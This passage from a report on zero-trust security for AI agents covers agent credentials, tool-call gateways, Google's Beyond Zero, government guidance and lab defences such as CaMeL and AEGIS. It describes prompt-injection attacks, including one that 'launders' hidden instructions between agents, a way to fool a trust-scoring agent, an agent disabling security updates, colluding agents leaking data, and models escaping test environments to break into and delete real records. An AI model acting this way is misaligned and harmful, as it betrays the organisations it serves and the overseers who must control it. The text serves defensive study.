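The first adaptation is to stop letting agents use human accounts. Fisher and Galluzzo report that people commonly give agents their personal or work credentials because it is quick. If an agent then uses a manager's account to send contracts, the logs show that the manager sent them, and an investigator cannot tell which of the two did. In banking or healthcare, where an organisation may have to prove who authorised a transaction, this could be a legal problem as well as a technical one.

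The six agencies want each agent to have its own cryptographic keys or certificates and an entry in a trusted registry that lists its permitted roles. Services should refuse any agent or key not in the registry, and the organisation should regularly compare the registry with the agents running. When an agent calls another agent or a service, both sides should prove their identity.

The agencies also recommend attestation. This helps if an attacker has replaced the agent's program, but not in the email example, where the program is unmodified and the malicious instruction is in the text it reads.

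It is harder to give an agent a separate identity when it runs on an employee's own computer. Many developers like to work this way, and the agent usually inherits the developer's account. Fisher and Galluzzo suggest running such agents in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where they can run code but reach little else. Public websites have even less control. A shop cannot easily tell a customer from an agent using the customer's password, and standards for marking the difference are at an early stage.

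### Credentials that expire with the task

Developers often give an agent an API key, a string of characters that lets a program use an online service. The key has the same weakness as a training job's long-lived password, and it also tends to grant access to everything the service offers.

A token limited to a single task is safer. It might allow the agent to read one customer's contracts at one named service for 30 minutes. Engineers can also bind the token to a private key with a protocol called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession. The agent signs each request with the key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it.

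As with a training job, a short token lifetime does little against an attacker who already controls the program. Agents are also fast, and one making ten calls a second can make 18,000 before a 30-minute token expires. Narrow permissions and a limit on the rate of calls matter more against hijacked agents.

### Delegation that can only narrow

Agents often pass work to other agents, so a credential needs to record who is acting and for whom. It should also never allow more than the credential it came from. Here is how that might look for the contract renewal:

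| Who is acting | On whose behalf | What the credential allows | Lifetime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales manager | Nobody else's | Read all contracts; read and send email; change prices | A working day |
| Assistant agent | The manager's | Read one customer's contracts; draft email | 30 minutes |
| Price-checking agent | The assistant's, for the manager | Read the prices in one contract | 5 minutes |

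If the assistant tries to give the price-checking agent permission to send email, the service that issues credentials refuses, because the assistant does not have that permission to pass on. If something goes wrong, an investigator can follow the chain of delegation back to the manager. The six agencies add that agents should not be able to change their own privileges, and that each delegation they make should expire at a set time and leave a record.

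The standards for authorising each action are partly in place. OAuth, which many websites use to let one service act for a user at another, can issue the necessary tokens. Its traditional permissions are broad, such as "read files". A newer extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a program request permission for a particular action on a particular resource. A specification called Transaction Tokens is meant to carry the details of the original request down a chain of agents.

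Narrowing each permission does not settle what an agent may do with several together. An agent might reveal a confidential merger by combining a staff list, a travel calendar and a set of invoices, each harmless enough alone. Booth and colleagues ask how an organisation should judge the sensitivity of such a combined answer and whether the user has a right to see it, which a system cannot determine by checking documents one by one.

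### A check on every tool call

An agent affects the outside world through its tools, so the natural place for a policy enforcement point is between the agent and the tool. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for finding and using them. A gateway on that route can handle a call as follows:

1. The language model proposes a call, for example to send an email with a certain attachment to a certain address.
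2. The gateway holds the call and sends its details to a policy decision point, along with the identities of the agent and the user and a description of the task.
3. The decision point applies its rules and returns a decision.
4. The gateway either makes the call or refuses it, and logs the result.

The gateway is a separate program from the model, so injected text can change what the model proposes but not the gateway's rules. If the renewal task allows the agent to draft email but not send it, the gateway blocks any attempt to send contracts to an attacker, even when the model follows the hidden text and nobody has recognised that text as an attack.

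Authorisation has to be checked at each call. In one of the six agencies' scenarios, a company connects a scheduling tool to its customer-support agent and grants broad access when the system starts. An attacker later takes over the tool. The agent keeps relying on the earlier access decisions, which lets the attacker move from support tickets to billing and refunds. The agencies therefore recommend a central policy decision point that verifies identity and permission for each request.

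Two gaps remain. The gateway checks only the calls that pass through it, and an agent with a command line on someone's laptop may be able to bypass it. The gateway also permits harmful actions that fall within the task. For example, an attacker who wants a better price could plant text that makes the agent add a generous discount to the draft it is supposed to write. A fixed rule about tools and addresses won't catch this. Catching it requires some judgement about what the user intended, which Google proposes to leave to AI.

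### Google's Beyond Zero

BeyondCorp decides whether a person on a particular device may open an application, while Beyond Zero decides whether a person or agent may perform a particular action on a particular piece of data. Valente and Zalewski divide Beyond Zero into four components.

The first, Autonomous Governance, uses AI to build an Enterprise Security World Model, a continually updated description of who works at the company, what data it holds and how sensitive that data is, and what each person or agent is currently supposed to be working on. The model draws on personnel records, project-management systems and past patterns of use. It might record that an employee's current assignment requires only the data of customers A, B and C.

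Event Intake tracks what people and agents do by collecting access logs from servers, signals from employees' devices, and the prompts agents receive, along with their plans and tool calls. Some of this data goes into a fast store for immediate decisions and the rest into a larger one for later analysis.

The Reasoning Engine decides whether to allow, deny or challenge a request. A fast mode compares the request with attributes the system has already prepared. A slower mode looks for patterns over many actions, such as an employee opening 500% more files than colleagues in similar jobs. Verdicts also affect later ones, so a suspicious request in one application can raise a person's risk level in another.

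Challenge Infrastructure carries out the interruptions. A challenge requires more evidence before the person gets access, such as a written justification, a touch of a security key, a selfie or a manager's approval. A containment lasts longer and removes some or all of the person's access. Passing a challenge can lift some containments, but others stay in place until the security team has investigated, perhaps by interviewing the person and their manager.

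The engine has two layers of policy. The "floor" is a set of static rules that always apply. The "ceiling" is the AI's judgement, which adds restrictions when an action looks unusual or risky. Valente and Zalewski keep the floor because a system in which every decision is dynamic is hard to verify. An auditor can work out what a fixed rule will do by reading it, but can only check a model's decisions by sampling them.

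### SalesGenie

The paper's main example is an internal agent called SalesGenie, which has permission to read sales reports. When an employee prompts it, the agent tries to query a highly sensitive strategic planning document in Google Drive.

| | BeyondCorp | Beyond Zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it knows about the requester | Agent and employee have valid identities and an authorised machine | Also that the employee covers only financial services accounts in the Northeast, and has recently tried to open unrelated data |
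| What it knows about the document | Nothing that affects the decision | Highly Confidential; usually only the strategy and finance teams open it |
| Rule | Both may read sales reports | Highly Confidential data requires a suitable work assignment |
| Result | Allow | Challenge |

Beyond Zero issues two challenges. The employee must confirm that they meant the agent to open the document, then get approval from the team that owns it. Meanwhile, the slower analysis reviews the employee's recent activity. In the example, the employee fails the challenges, the analysis finds signs of an attempt to take data out of the company, and the system contains the employee. Valente and Zalewski expect the system to pass only a tiny percentage of such containments to a human and make the rest by itself.

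The example understates what ordinary file permissions can do. They would also have stopped SalesGenie if the document's owners had shared it only with the strategy and finance teams. Valente and Zalewski consider such permission lists too coarse, and people do overshare files and forget to remove access when colleagues change jobs. But tidier sharing settings would provide part of the benefit in this case.

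The rule that triggers the challenge is also quite simple. It compares a label on the document with a record of the employee's work. AI is used earlier, to label the document and work out what the employee's job requires. This makes the decision itself easy to audit, but the decision still depends on the AI's label. If the AI had labelled the planning document as routine, the same rule would have let SalesGenie read it.

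The first challenge is well suited to countering prompt injection, because an employee who asked for a sales summary has good reason to refuse when asked to approve access to a strategy document. But a hijacked agent can build up a record of suspicious requests in the employee's name, and the system may then unfairly revoke the employee's access for something a malicious email caused. If the agent has its own identity, the system can contain the agent without restricting the employee.

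### How far to trust the AI that judges requests

*Beyond Zero* describes a vision and gives no figures for reduced breaches, false alarms or missed attacks. In July 2026, Adkins and Ramamoorthy (2026), who both work at Google, wrote in *Going Beyond Zero* that the company's early internal prototypes and deployments showed better detection of access abuse, but they gave no numbers. They promised further papers with data from the deployment.

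The engine could be tricked in the way Rose and colleagues warned of in 2020, because it has to read prompts, agents' plans and employees' written justifications, all of which may contain text from an attacker. An attacker could also make modest use of a stolen account for weeks, until the engine classified the activity as normal. Valente and Zalewski do not discuss attacks on the engine.

The floor set by the static rules is a partial defence. If the AI can only add restrictions, an attacker who fools it gets no more access than those rules already allow. But the static rules can use attributes that AI has generated, such as a document's sensitivity or the subject of an employee's work, so an attacker who corrupts those attributes weakens the floor too. Valente and Zalewski also envisage that a mature system could waive some checks, such as touching a security key, when the engine rates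 the risk as low. An attacker could then avoid those checks by looking ordinary. The design would be safer if AI could only tighten access, though employees would have to put up with more interruptions.

The need to avoid delay limits what the engine can do. Valente and Zalewski write that Google needs to authorise tens of millions of machine actions per second, although elsewhere they mention thousands of decisions, and they don't say how long one check takes. Their solution is to do most of the reasoning in advance. The prepared information can therefore be out of date, so someone who joined a project that morning may face challenges until it is updated.

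The slower analysis has to run after access has begun. Valente and Zalewski expect AI to complete in minutes investigations that now take hours or days. That would help greatly against a human intruder who opens a file every so often, but an agent that opens ten files a second would get through 3,000 in five minutes. The fast rules therefore have to catch most misuse by agents, even though they can't make subtle judgements about intent.

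All this depends on detailed information about staff, which may include the organisational chart, work assignments, browser activity, and the files and running programs on a person's device. In one of the paper's scenarios, an administrator uses another window to look up basic questions about a system that any experienced colleague could answer. The authorisation system records this as a sign of risk and later asks the administrator to touch a security key before a sensitive operation.

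The signal is useful because a stranger with a stolen account might well need to look up such things, but so might a new or tired administrator. Employees who know that the security system monitors their searches may ask fewer questions. The paper suggests no limits on how long a company may keep this data or who may see it, and an intruder who reached the data could use it to find the company's secrets and the people with access to them. Monitoring agents is easier to justify, though their logs include what employees typed to them.

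### The caution of the six agencies

The six agencies published their guidance in May 2026, the same month as *Beyond Zero*. It sorts the risks of agents into five categories.

| Category | What can go wrong | An example from the guidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Privilege | An agent has too much access, or someone impersonates it | An attacker takes over a minor tool in a purchasing agent's workflow, then changes contracts and approves payments |
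| Design and configuration | Engineers set the system up insecurely | A support agent relies on permissions granted at start-up |
| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in a harmful way | An agent that should maximise uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | Faults spread between connected agents and tools | One agent accepts another's invented output as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell what caused an action | Several agents together make a wrong payment, and their logs are in fragments |

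The agencies want organisations to secure agents by extending the frameworks they already have, including zero trust, least privilege and incident response, rather than by creating a separate branch of security. Much of their technical advice matches Google's, such as a decision for each request, an identity for each agent and continuous monitoring. They also suggest a trust score that falls when an agent behaves oddly and a second agent that checks new tasks against policy, so they do not object in principle to AI helping to judge AI.

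The agencies differ from Google over what agents should do in the meantime. They recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. They also ask organisations to consider whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since dropping or simplifying the task may be safer. In its paper, Google assumes that agents will work throughout the company, among its most sensitive data, and considers how to make that safe.

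The agencies' rule would have prevented the SalesGenie incident by keeping an agent like that away from strategic plans. It also fits the evidence better, because nobody has yet published figures showing that a system like Beyond Zero can contain agents working on sensitive data. But the agencies write in their introduction that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence and support "mission-critical capabilities". Organisations that already use agents this way will find advice to stick to low-risk tasks less useful, and will need the detailed controls as well.

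The agencies require a human to approve high-impact actions beforehand, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. When an agent is uncertain, it should stop and refer the matter to a person. Google would let software contain people without asking anyone. This is compatible with the agencies' rule because a mistaken containment usually causes some lost work and a security team can undo it, whereas nobody can recall data that has left the company.

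Agents that ask for human approval too often can train people to approve requests just to make them stop. Fisher and Galluzzo compare this with a known attack in which a thief who has someone's password keeps sending login requests to their phone until they tap "approve". If one person supervises ten agents that each ask for approval 20 times a day, spending two minutes on each request takes six hours and 40 minutes a day. Most people will start approving requests without checking them long before then.

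Approval therefore works best when requests are rare, which is a good reason to follow the agencies in ranking actions by impact and reversibility. Fisher and Galluzzo mention another method, in which the user approves a plan of actions once, at the start. The gateway would then have to keep the agent to the plan, because a prompt injection can arrive partway through.

### NIST's unfinished standards

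Organisations that want to build to an official standard will have to wait. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues published their concept paper to prepare a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds working examples from commercial products and writes guides to them. The paper drew over 600 formal responses. Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), an abstract for a NIST talk on 10 November, still describes the project as "planned". In October, NIST published the second post in its series on agent identity, Booth and colleagues' *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

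NIST has made more progress on the credentials themselves. In September it finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026). The guidelines cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens, according to Jadhav's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (2026). They apply to tokens in general, so organisations can use them for their agents now.

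A second NIST project concerns control overlays, which adapt SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, to particular kinds of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* announced plans in August 2025 for overlays on several uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. In October 2026, the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed both agent overlays as proposals and offered an outline only for predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifications. The project's name changed that month, after an executive order told US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

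A group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), an identity standards body, told NIST that agents and their users expect detailed answers from identity systems that are "still maturing". In August Doug Cossa, a senior US intelligence official, said that the government had no unified way to establish the identity of AI agents across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

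NIST's identity project will also start with the easier case, agents inside an organisation, where the same people control the agent, the tools and the registry. Booth and colleagues may cover agents from untrusted outside sources later, so the first guide will be of little use to a bank whose customers send their own agents to its website.

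## Laboratory tests of zero-trust designs for AI

Research groups have built and tested smaller systems with aims similar to Beyond Zero's. One important measure in these tests is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the agent to do something harmful. The share of legitimate tasks completed matters just as much, because an agent that does nothing can't be hijacked. Delay also matters, since every check takes time.

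Most figures on prompt injection come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent works with simulated email, messaging, banking and travel accounts. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked versions of them, each of which pairs a task with an attacker's goal hidden in material the agent reads.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the agent's actions, instead of trying to recognise malicious text. For example, if a user asks an agent to send Julie a summary of all job applicants on Slack, the planning model sees the user's request but not the text the applicants wrote.

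1. A "privileged" model sees the request and the list of tools, but none of the applicants' data. It writes a short program that fetches the records, has them summarised and sends the summary to Julie.
2. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the records and writes the summary. The privileged model never sees the result.
3. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, tags each value with its source and with who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension, explains.
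4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these tags against a security policy and makes or refuses the call.

If an applicant's record contains an instruction to email everything to an outsider, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but the model cannot send email and the program has no step that sends it. The attacker can still corrupt the summary.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt et al., 2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in the original AgentDojo test while task performance stayed comparable. In later tests, CaMeL again stopped nearly all attacks, but its effect on task performance depended heavily on the model.

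In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) compared CaMeL with three other defences and with their own design, also called CapLite, on 15 openly available models, 13 of them small. They counted only the 929 attacks per model that require a tool call, for a total of 13,935 attempts per defence.

| Defence | What it enforces | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed | Tokens per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
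| None | Nothing | 2,322 | 59.4% | 28,000 |
| Progent | A privilege policy written by the agent's model | 676 | 43.8% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | A graph of tool calls planned in advance | 435 | 40.1% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | A planned sequence of calls and a checklist for their details | 214 | 35.7% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | A program written by the agent's model | 20 | 24.9% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | Fixed rules, and values stated by the user | 0 | 28.1% | 17,100 |

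From the undefended agent down to CaMeL, agents that allowed fewer successful attacks also completed fewer tasks. CaMeL completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent, mainly because small models are bad at writing programs that run. On one model, 68% of attempts produced no usable program. DRIFT blocked every attack on four of the models but completed fewer than 10% of tasks on them, so its perfect security scores there don't show that it is a useful defense.

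Xu and colleagues report that CaMeL used more than three times as many tokens as the undefended agent, partly because each attempt to repair a broken program needs another call to the model. They do not report running times, but CaMeL was presumably a good deal slower too.

CapLite needs less computation because the model doesn't write a program or a policy. Before the agent reads any outside material, CapLite commits to every action that will change something. It then allows an action only if its critical values, such as the recipient or amount, appear in the user's request. If the user writes "pay the amount on the invoice", CapLite has to ask for confirmation. Nobody answered such questions in the test, so these tasks counted as failures. Xu and colleagues wrote two attacks aimed at CapLite's design, and neither succeeded. They left out attacks that only try to plant a sentence in the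 agent's answer, because CapLite does not defend against those.

CaMeL lowers task success less for stronger models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, including a member of the original CaMeL team, tested it on 112 industrial maintenance tasks that required several agents to work together. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

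Peters-Gill and colleagues also adapted AgentDojo for groups of agents, and in that version GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks with no defence. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether CaMeL makes that model safer. They warn that the result does not mean the model is immune, since participants in a large public competition found successful attacks on every frontier model tested.

### When one agent instructs another

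CaMeL's separation can fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave the job-applicant task to three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinating agent got the records from a database agent, then sent a notification agent a message with a summary to forward to Julie. The summary contained the attacker's hidden instruction. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its privileged model read the instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

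They call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted text becomes trusted by passing from one agent to another. They also prove that, under mild assumptions about what users may ask for, any hierarchy of such agents with at least one untrusted data source has this weakness.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for instructions and another for data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Across the five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. On the maintenance tasks, the second channel reduced the share of work completed by another 3.2 percentage points.

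Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off CaMeL's security policies, so the zero comes from testing the separation alone. They also acknowledge a flaw in the interpreter, which can leave a value marked as trusted even when an untrusted email determined which value the program chose. The attacks in the benchmark did not exploit this flaw, but others could.

Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, consider what should happen to the rest of a chain once one agent in it has gone wrong. Take a sales manager's assistant agent that hands a contract to a price-checking agent. If someone hijacks the assistant, the price-checker's credential is still valid, so an ordinary check would let it carry on. Agent-ZTA instead recalculates each agent's permissions at every request:

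current permissions = delegated permissions ∩ what the affected branch may do ∩ what policy allows given the state of the chain

A branch is one line of delegated work, and it can be in normal, restricted or "jail" mode. Warnings travel in both directions between the assistant and the price-checker. If the assistant is hijacked, the system can remove the price-checker's right to change anything. If the price-checker has read a poisoned contract, the system can reassess the assistant's work on that contract while the assistant's unrelated work continues. If a required report on an agent's state is missing or out of date, the system refuses the request.

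Agent-ZTA has no prototype, so there are no figures for blocked attacks, completed tasks or delay. Khan and Syed label their table of example decisions "not empirical measurements". They prove that an agent can never gain more permissions than someone delegated to it, which follows directly from computing permissions as an intersection. The harder questions are how much legitimate work the restrictions would block and whether warnings would arrive in time. Agent-ZTA also depends on some other system to raise the warning, so an undetected hijacking would not change the agent's permissions.

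### Monitoring agents on a supercomputer

AEGIS, the prototype that Li and colleagues built for shared scientific computers, could raise such warnings. It applies attestation to behaviour instead of software, checking what an agent does against a signed profile of what its task requires. The profile covers the files, network addresses and tools the agent may use, how much data it may send, and which other agents it may share data with.

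In AEGIS, a monitor in each machine's operating system records the agent's file access, network connections and programs, and sends a signed report to a central verifier every second. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the agent down, cut off its access to shared files, suspend its job, or end the job and revoke its credentials. The verifier also compares agents with one another, because two agents may be secretly passing data if one writes to a shared folder and the other soon reads from it.

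In the threat model, an attacker can plant text or compromise a tool but does not control the operating system, the job scheduler or the verifier. Li and colleagues built four attacks that fit this model: a poisoned data file, instructions left in a shared temporary folder, a compromised tool, and two agents working together to send data out. On a real machine, AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, with a median detection time of about half a second.

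The half-second delay reflects the test set-up, because the researchers launched each attack midway between two reports. When reports came every ten seconds, detection took five seconds. AEGIS detects violations only after they begin, so some data had already left by then, between 50 and 519 bytes in the median runs. Even 50 bytes is more than enough to hold a 256-bit encryption key, which takes up 32 bytes. The amounts were small partly because these attacks tried to send little. At 10 gigabits per second, an attacker could send 625 megabytes in half a second. The published delays do not include the time needed to halt the job after detection.

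The verifier used about 0.04% of the processor's time. In a worst-case stress test that only read files, monitoring slowed the reads by 28%. In a simulation of mixed work, total overhead was 1.1% with 10 agents and 4% with 500.

Li and colleagues tested AEGIS for false alarms on six legitimate workflows with 42 actions in total, and it raised no alerts. Even if those actions were a random sample of real work, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%. At that rate, an agent that takes a thousand actions a day would trigger about 70 false alarms daily.

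The choice of attacks is a bigger problem, because the researchers wrote both the attacks and the defence, and the two match closely. When they switched off any one of four specialised checks in a simulation, AEGIS missed only the attack that check was meant to catch. This confirms that each check is useful, but an attack that none of the four was designed for might get through. Other defences caught at most two of the four attacks, but the researchers tested them on the same attacks and used their own versions of those defences.

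### Letting language models decide

AEGIS and CaMeL leave the final decision to ordinary code, but Roy, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) give it to language models in *Agentic-ZTA*. Their policy decision point is a group of agents, each responsible for one subject such as identity, certificates, known threats or the state of a device. They tested it on a simulated military network in which drones, sensors and command posts from several countries share data.

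Three "core" agents, for identity, certificates and threats, can each refuse a request outright. If none of those consulted does, other agents join in, and every agent gives a trust score s and a confidence c, both between 0 and 1. The system combines them into an average weighted by confidence:

T = (c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + … + cₙsₙ) / (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

It grants access if T reaches the threshold for that part of the network, which is 0.85 for classified data.

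Roy and colleagues first tested whether such agents are accurate enough, using 160 artificial requests. Half should have been refused, for reasons such as failed authentication or outdated software. The agents decided 95% of the requests correctly, wrongly admitting three and wrongly refusing five. (The results table lists 78 bad requests and 82 good ones, but two of its entries appear to have been swapped.) A conventional program that applied the same policies as fixed rules decided all 160 correctly.

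They argue that language models are still worth using because they can recognise new threats that no rule covers. Their test cannot support this argument, because the existing rules could decide every request in it. A better test would include attacks that the rules miss.

The second question is whether people can audit the decisions. The system logs each agent's reasons, the policy it looked up and the final score, which is more than many access systems record. In a test of seven queries, it ranked the correct policy first for six. But to test whether the system decides repeated requests consistently, Roy and colleagues only replayed one valid request many times. They also didn't check whether auditors could rely on the explanations. Their account of a drone with a copied certificate is inconsistent. They write at one point that the certificate agent refused the request, but their results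 table lists that agent as approving it and the identity agent as refusing it.

The prototype is currently too slow to work in real time, as the researchers acknowledge. Its decisions took between 46 and 134 seconds, compared with 0.7 milliseconds for the fixed rules, and fifty simultaneous requests took 82 minutes. The researchers used ordinary processors and expect graphics chips to be much faster, but they haven't tested this.

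The researchers did not test prompt injection either, although the agents read request data that an attacker could influence. They argue that a compromised agent could block access but never grant it alone. Under their formula, however, one compromised agent can turn a refusal into an approval if the others give high scores. Suppose three agents give a score of 0.9 with confidence 0.7, and a fourth, which has noticed a tampered device, gives 0.3 with confidence 0.9. T is 0.72, and the system refuses access to classified data. If an attacker tricks the fourth agent into giving 1.0, T rises to 0.93 and the system grants access. All the agents also run on the same model, Llama 3.1, so text that fools one may well fool the others.

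### Adaptive attackers and old permissions

A laboratory test can show that a design blocks a specific attack when the design's assumptions hold. There is reason to expect CaMeL and CapLite to block attacks beyond those tested, because by design their protection does not depend on how the attacker words the hidden text. But a real attacker can study the defence and look for gaps.

Defences that rely on the model itself to resist malicious text have done very badly against attackers who adapt to them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which adaptive attacks raised the success rate from near zero to over 90%. The paper also tests Progent, which enforces its policy outside the model. The fixed attack succeeded 4.2% of the time and the adaptive attack 2.6%. This is encouraging, but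 the test was very small, and the adaptive attack may have done worse simply because it was poorly designed. The paper leaves tests of CaMeL to future work.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL's design for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. An attack that imitated a cookie notice and another that manipulated the pixels on the screen both got past the additional checks in the adapted design. The researchers suggest that advertisers could use such attacks to send agents to their product pages.

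CaMeL can't be used at all in some other settings. In a benchmark called DoomArena, the attacker monitors the conversation between user and agent and alters the database accordingly. These attacks succeeded 89% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro with no defense. According to *CausalArmor* (2026), CaMeL can't be applied there because the user makes requests one at a time during a conversation.

Real organisations also have years of accumulated permissions, which none of these tests reproduces. AgentDojo has 74 tools, and its designers know which ones each task needs. Li and colleagues wrote profiles for a handful of workflows and concede that AEGIS depends on the quality of its profiles, since it does not count an action as a violation if a profile wrongly permits it. Suppose an employee has changed teams three times and can still open all the old project folders. If an administrator builds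 the agent's profile from that employee's existing access, a hijacked agent could read all of them without raising an alert. A stricter profile would prevent this, but someone would first have to find out which old permissions the employee still uses.

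## What incidents, red-team tests and audits show about zero trust

Two of the best-documented security failures of 2026 involve Anthropic. In one, outsiders got into its business software, and in the other, its own models broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

### The Cathedral intrusion

Cathedral, a startup founded in 2026 by former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, sells AI security tools to companies and the US government. Under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which invites outsiders to find and report weaknesses, Cathedral's researchers ran AI agents against Anthropic. In less than 12 hours, the agents found a way into internal systems through third-party software that Anthropic used for administration and sales. They reached meeting records, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages about advanced AI models. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's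 *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) summarises the *Washington Post*'s reporting on a draft of Cathedral's findings.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including some business contacts and basic user account records. It said that its source code, its model weights and customers' conversations with its models had stayed out of reach. It disabled the affected software until the vendor confirmed a fix. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, notes that nobody has named the vendors or the specific weaknesses, so outsiders can't tell which control failed. The most likely one is least privilege for outside software, since a flaw in a sales tool should not give access to salary records and Slack.

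The companies disagree about how serious this was. Cathedral called it a wake-up call for American companies, because weaknesses in ordinary business software were enough to endanger a very advanced organisation. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, broken some of the programme's rules and not disclosed everything it did. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum. Both have an interest in their version, since Anthropic would prefer the intrusion to look small and Cathedral sells protection against this kind of attack. According to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026), Cathedral has raised $160 million and works for at least three federal agencies.

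Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, read the draft at the newspaper's invitation. Stamos thought that the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, even though every company finds this difficult.

The attack may have lasted longer than the 12 hours. Anthropic says that Cathedral first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. If so, the controls on that software held, and the attackers succeeded only after they moved to a target with weaker protection.

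The weights may have stayed safe because of segmentation or, more simply, because Cathedral stopped. A spy would have tried to get from the personnel system to a training cluster, but a researcher who keeps access to a minimum has no reason to. The Slack messages may also have been valuable, if they contained any of the "algorithmic insights" that RAND wants companies to protect.

Anthropic's monitoring "flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it to us", a spokesperson said, and the company cut off access the same day. That response was faster than for most breaches. But it is unclear from the statement how much the agents had already read when the first alert came, and which of their actions the monitoring missed.

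Anthropic had trouble with a supplier's access in April too. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a handful of people in a private Discord chat had used the company's restricted Mythos model on the day it was announced. One of them worked for Anthropic as a third-party contractor. The group guessed where to find the model using information that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. If the report is right, the model was protected partly because outsiders did not know its location. Zero trust assumes that an attacker already knows such things and relies on checking whether each user is authorized.

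### Anthropic's models on the open internet

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three it found, and in September Anthropic added a fourth that the first search had missed.

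In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions described the test environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environment, which an outside partner built, connected to the internet.

| Model | What it reached | How it ended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Systems belonging to third parties | The model had tried to abort the task earlier and could not |
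| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A real company's credentials and several hundred rows of a live database; it also deleted records | No run stopped because the target was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that installed its malicious software package; then a security company's database | The public package library removed the package after about an hour |
| Internal research model | One company's application, after a scan of about 9,000 targets | The model concluded that the target was real and stopped |

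This was a failure of egress control. The environments should have refused every connection to the outside but allowed them all, which left outsiders unprotected from Anthropic's models. Segmentation protected Anthropic itself well, because Anthropic ran the tests on separate machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems or its customers' data.

The organisations the models attacked had weak controls of their own. According to Anthropic, the models got in with basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords and services that required no authentication. Services that checked every request would have been a second barrier.

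The Opus 4.6 incident took place in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusions. After discovering the fourth case, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment, even though it had started a large security programme in April. The company had set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, required internal services to verify each other's identity, reduced the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. These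 are good zero-trust measures, but the programme overlooked model evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

Anthropic now asks partners to block internet access by default, verify the block before every evaluation and monitor each run as it happens. It also asks that the instructions say "You should not access the internet" instead of claiming that there is no access. The rewording may help, but only the network block works on a model that ignores the instruction.

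In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September, after closer study showed that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real. Mythos 5 usually went ahead even when the researchers edited the record to make that evidence plainer. This makes egress control more important, because network designers can't rely on a model to notice that it has mistaken the real internet for a simulation.

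### Guessing what a missing control would have done

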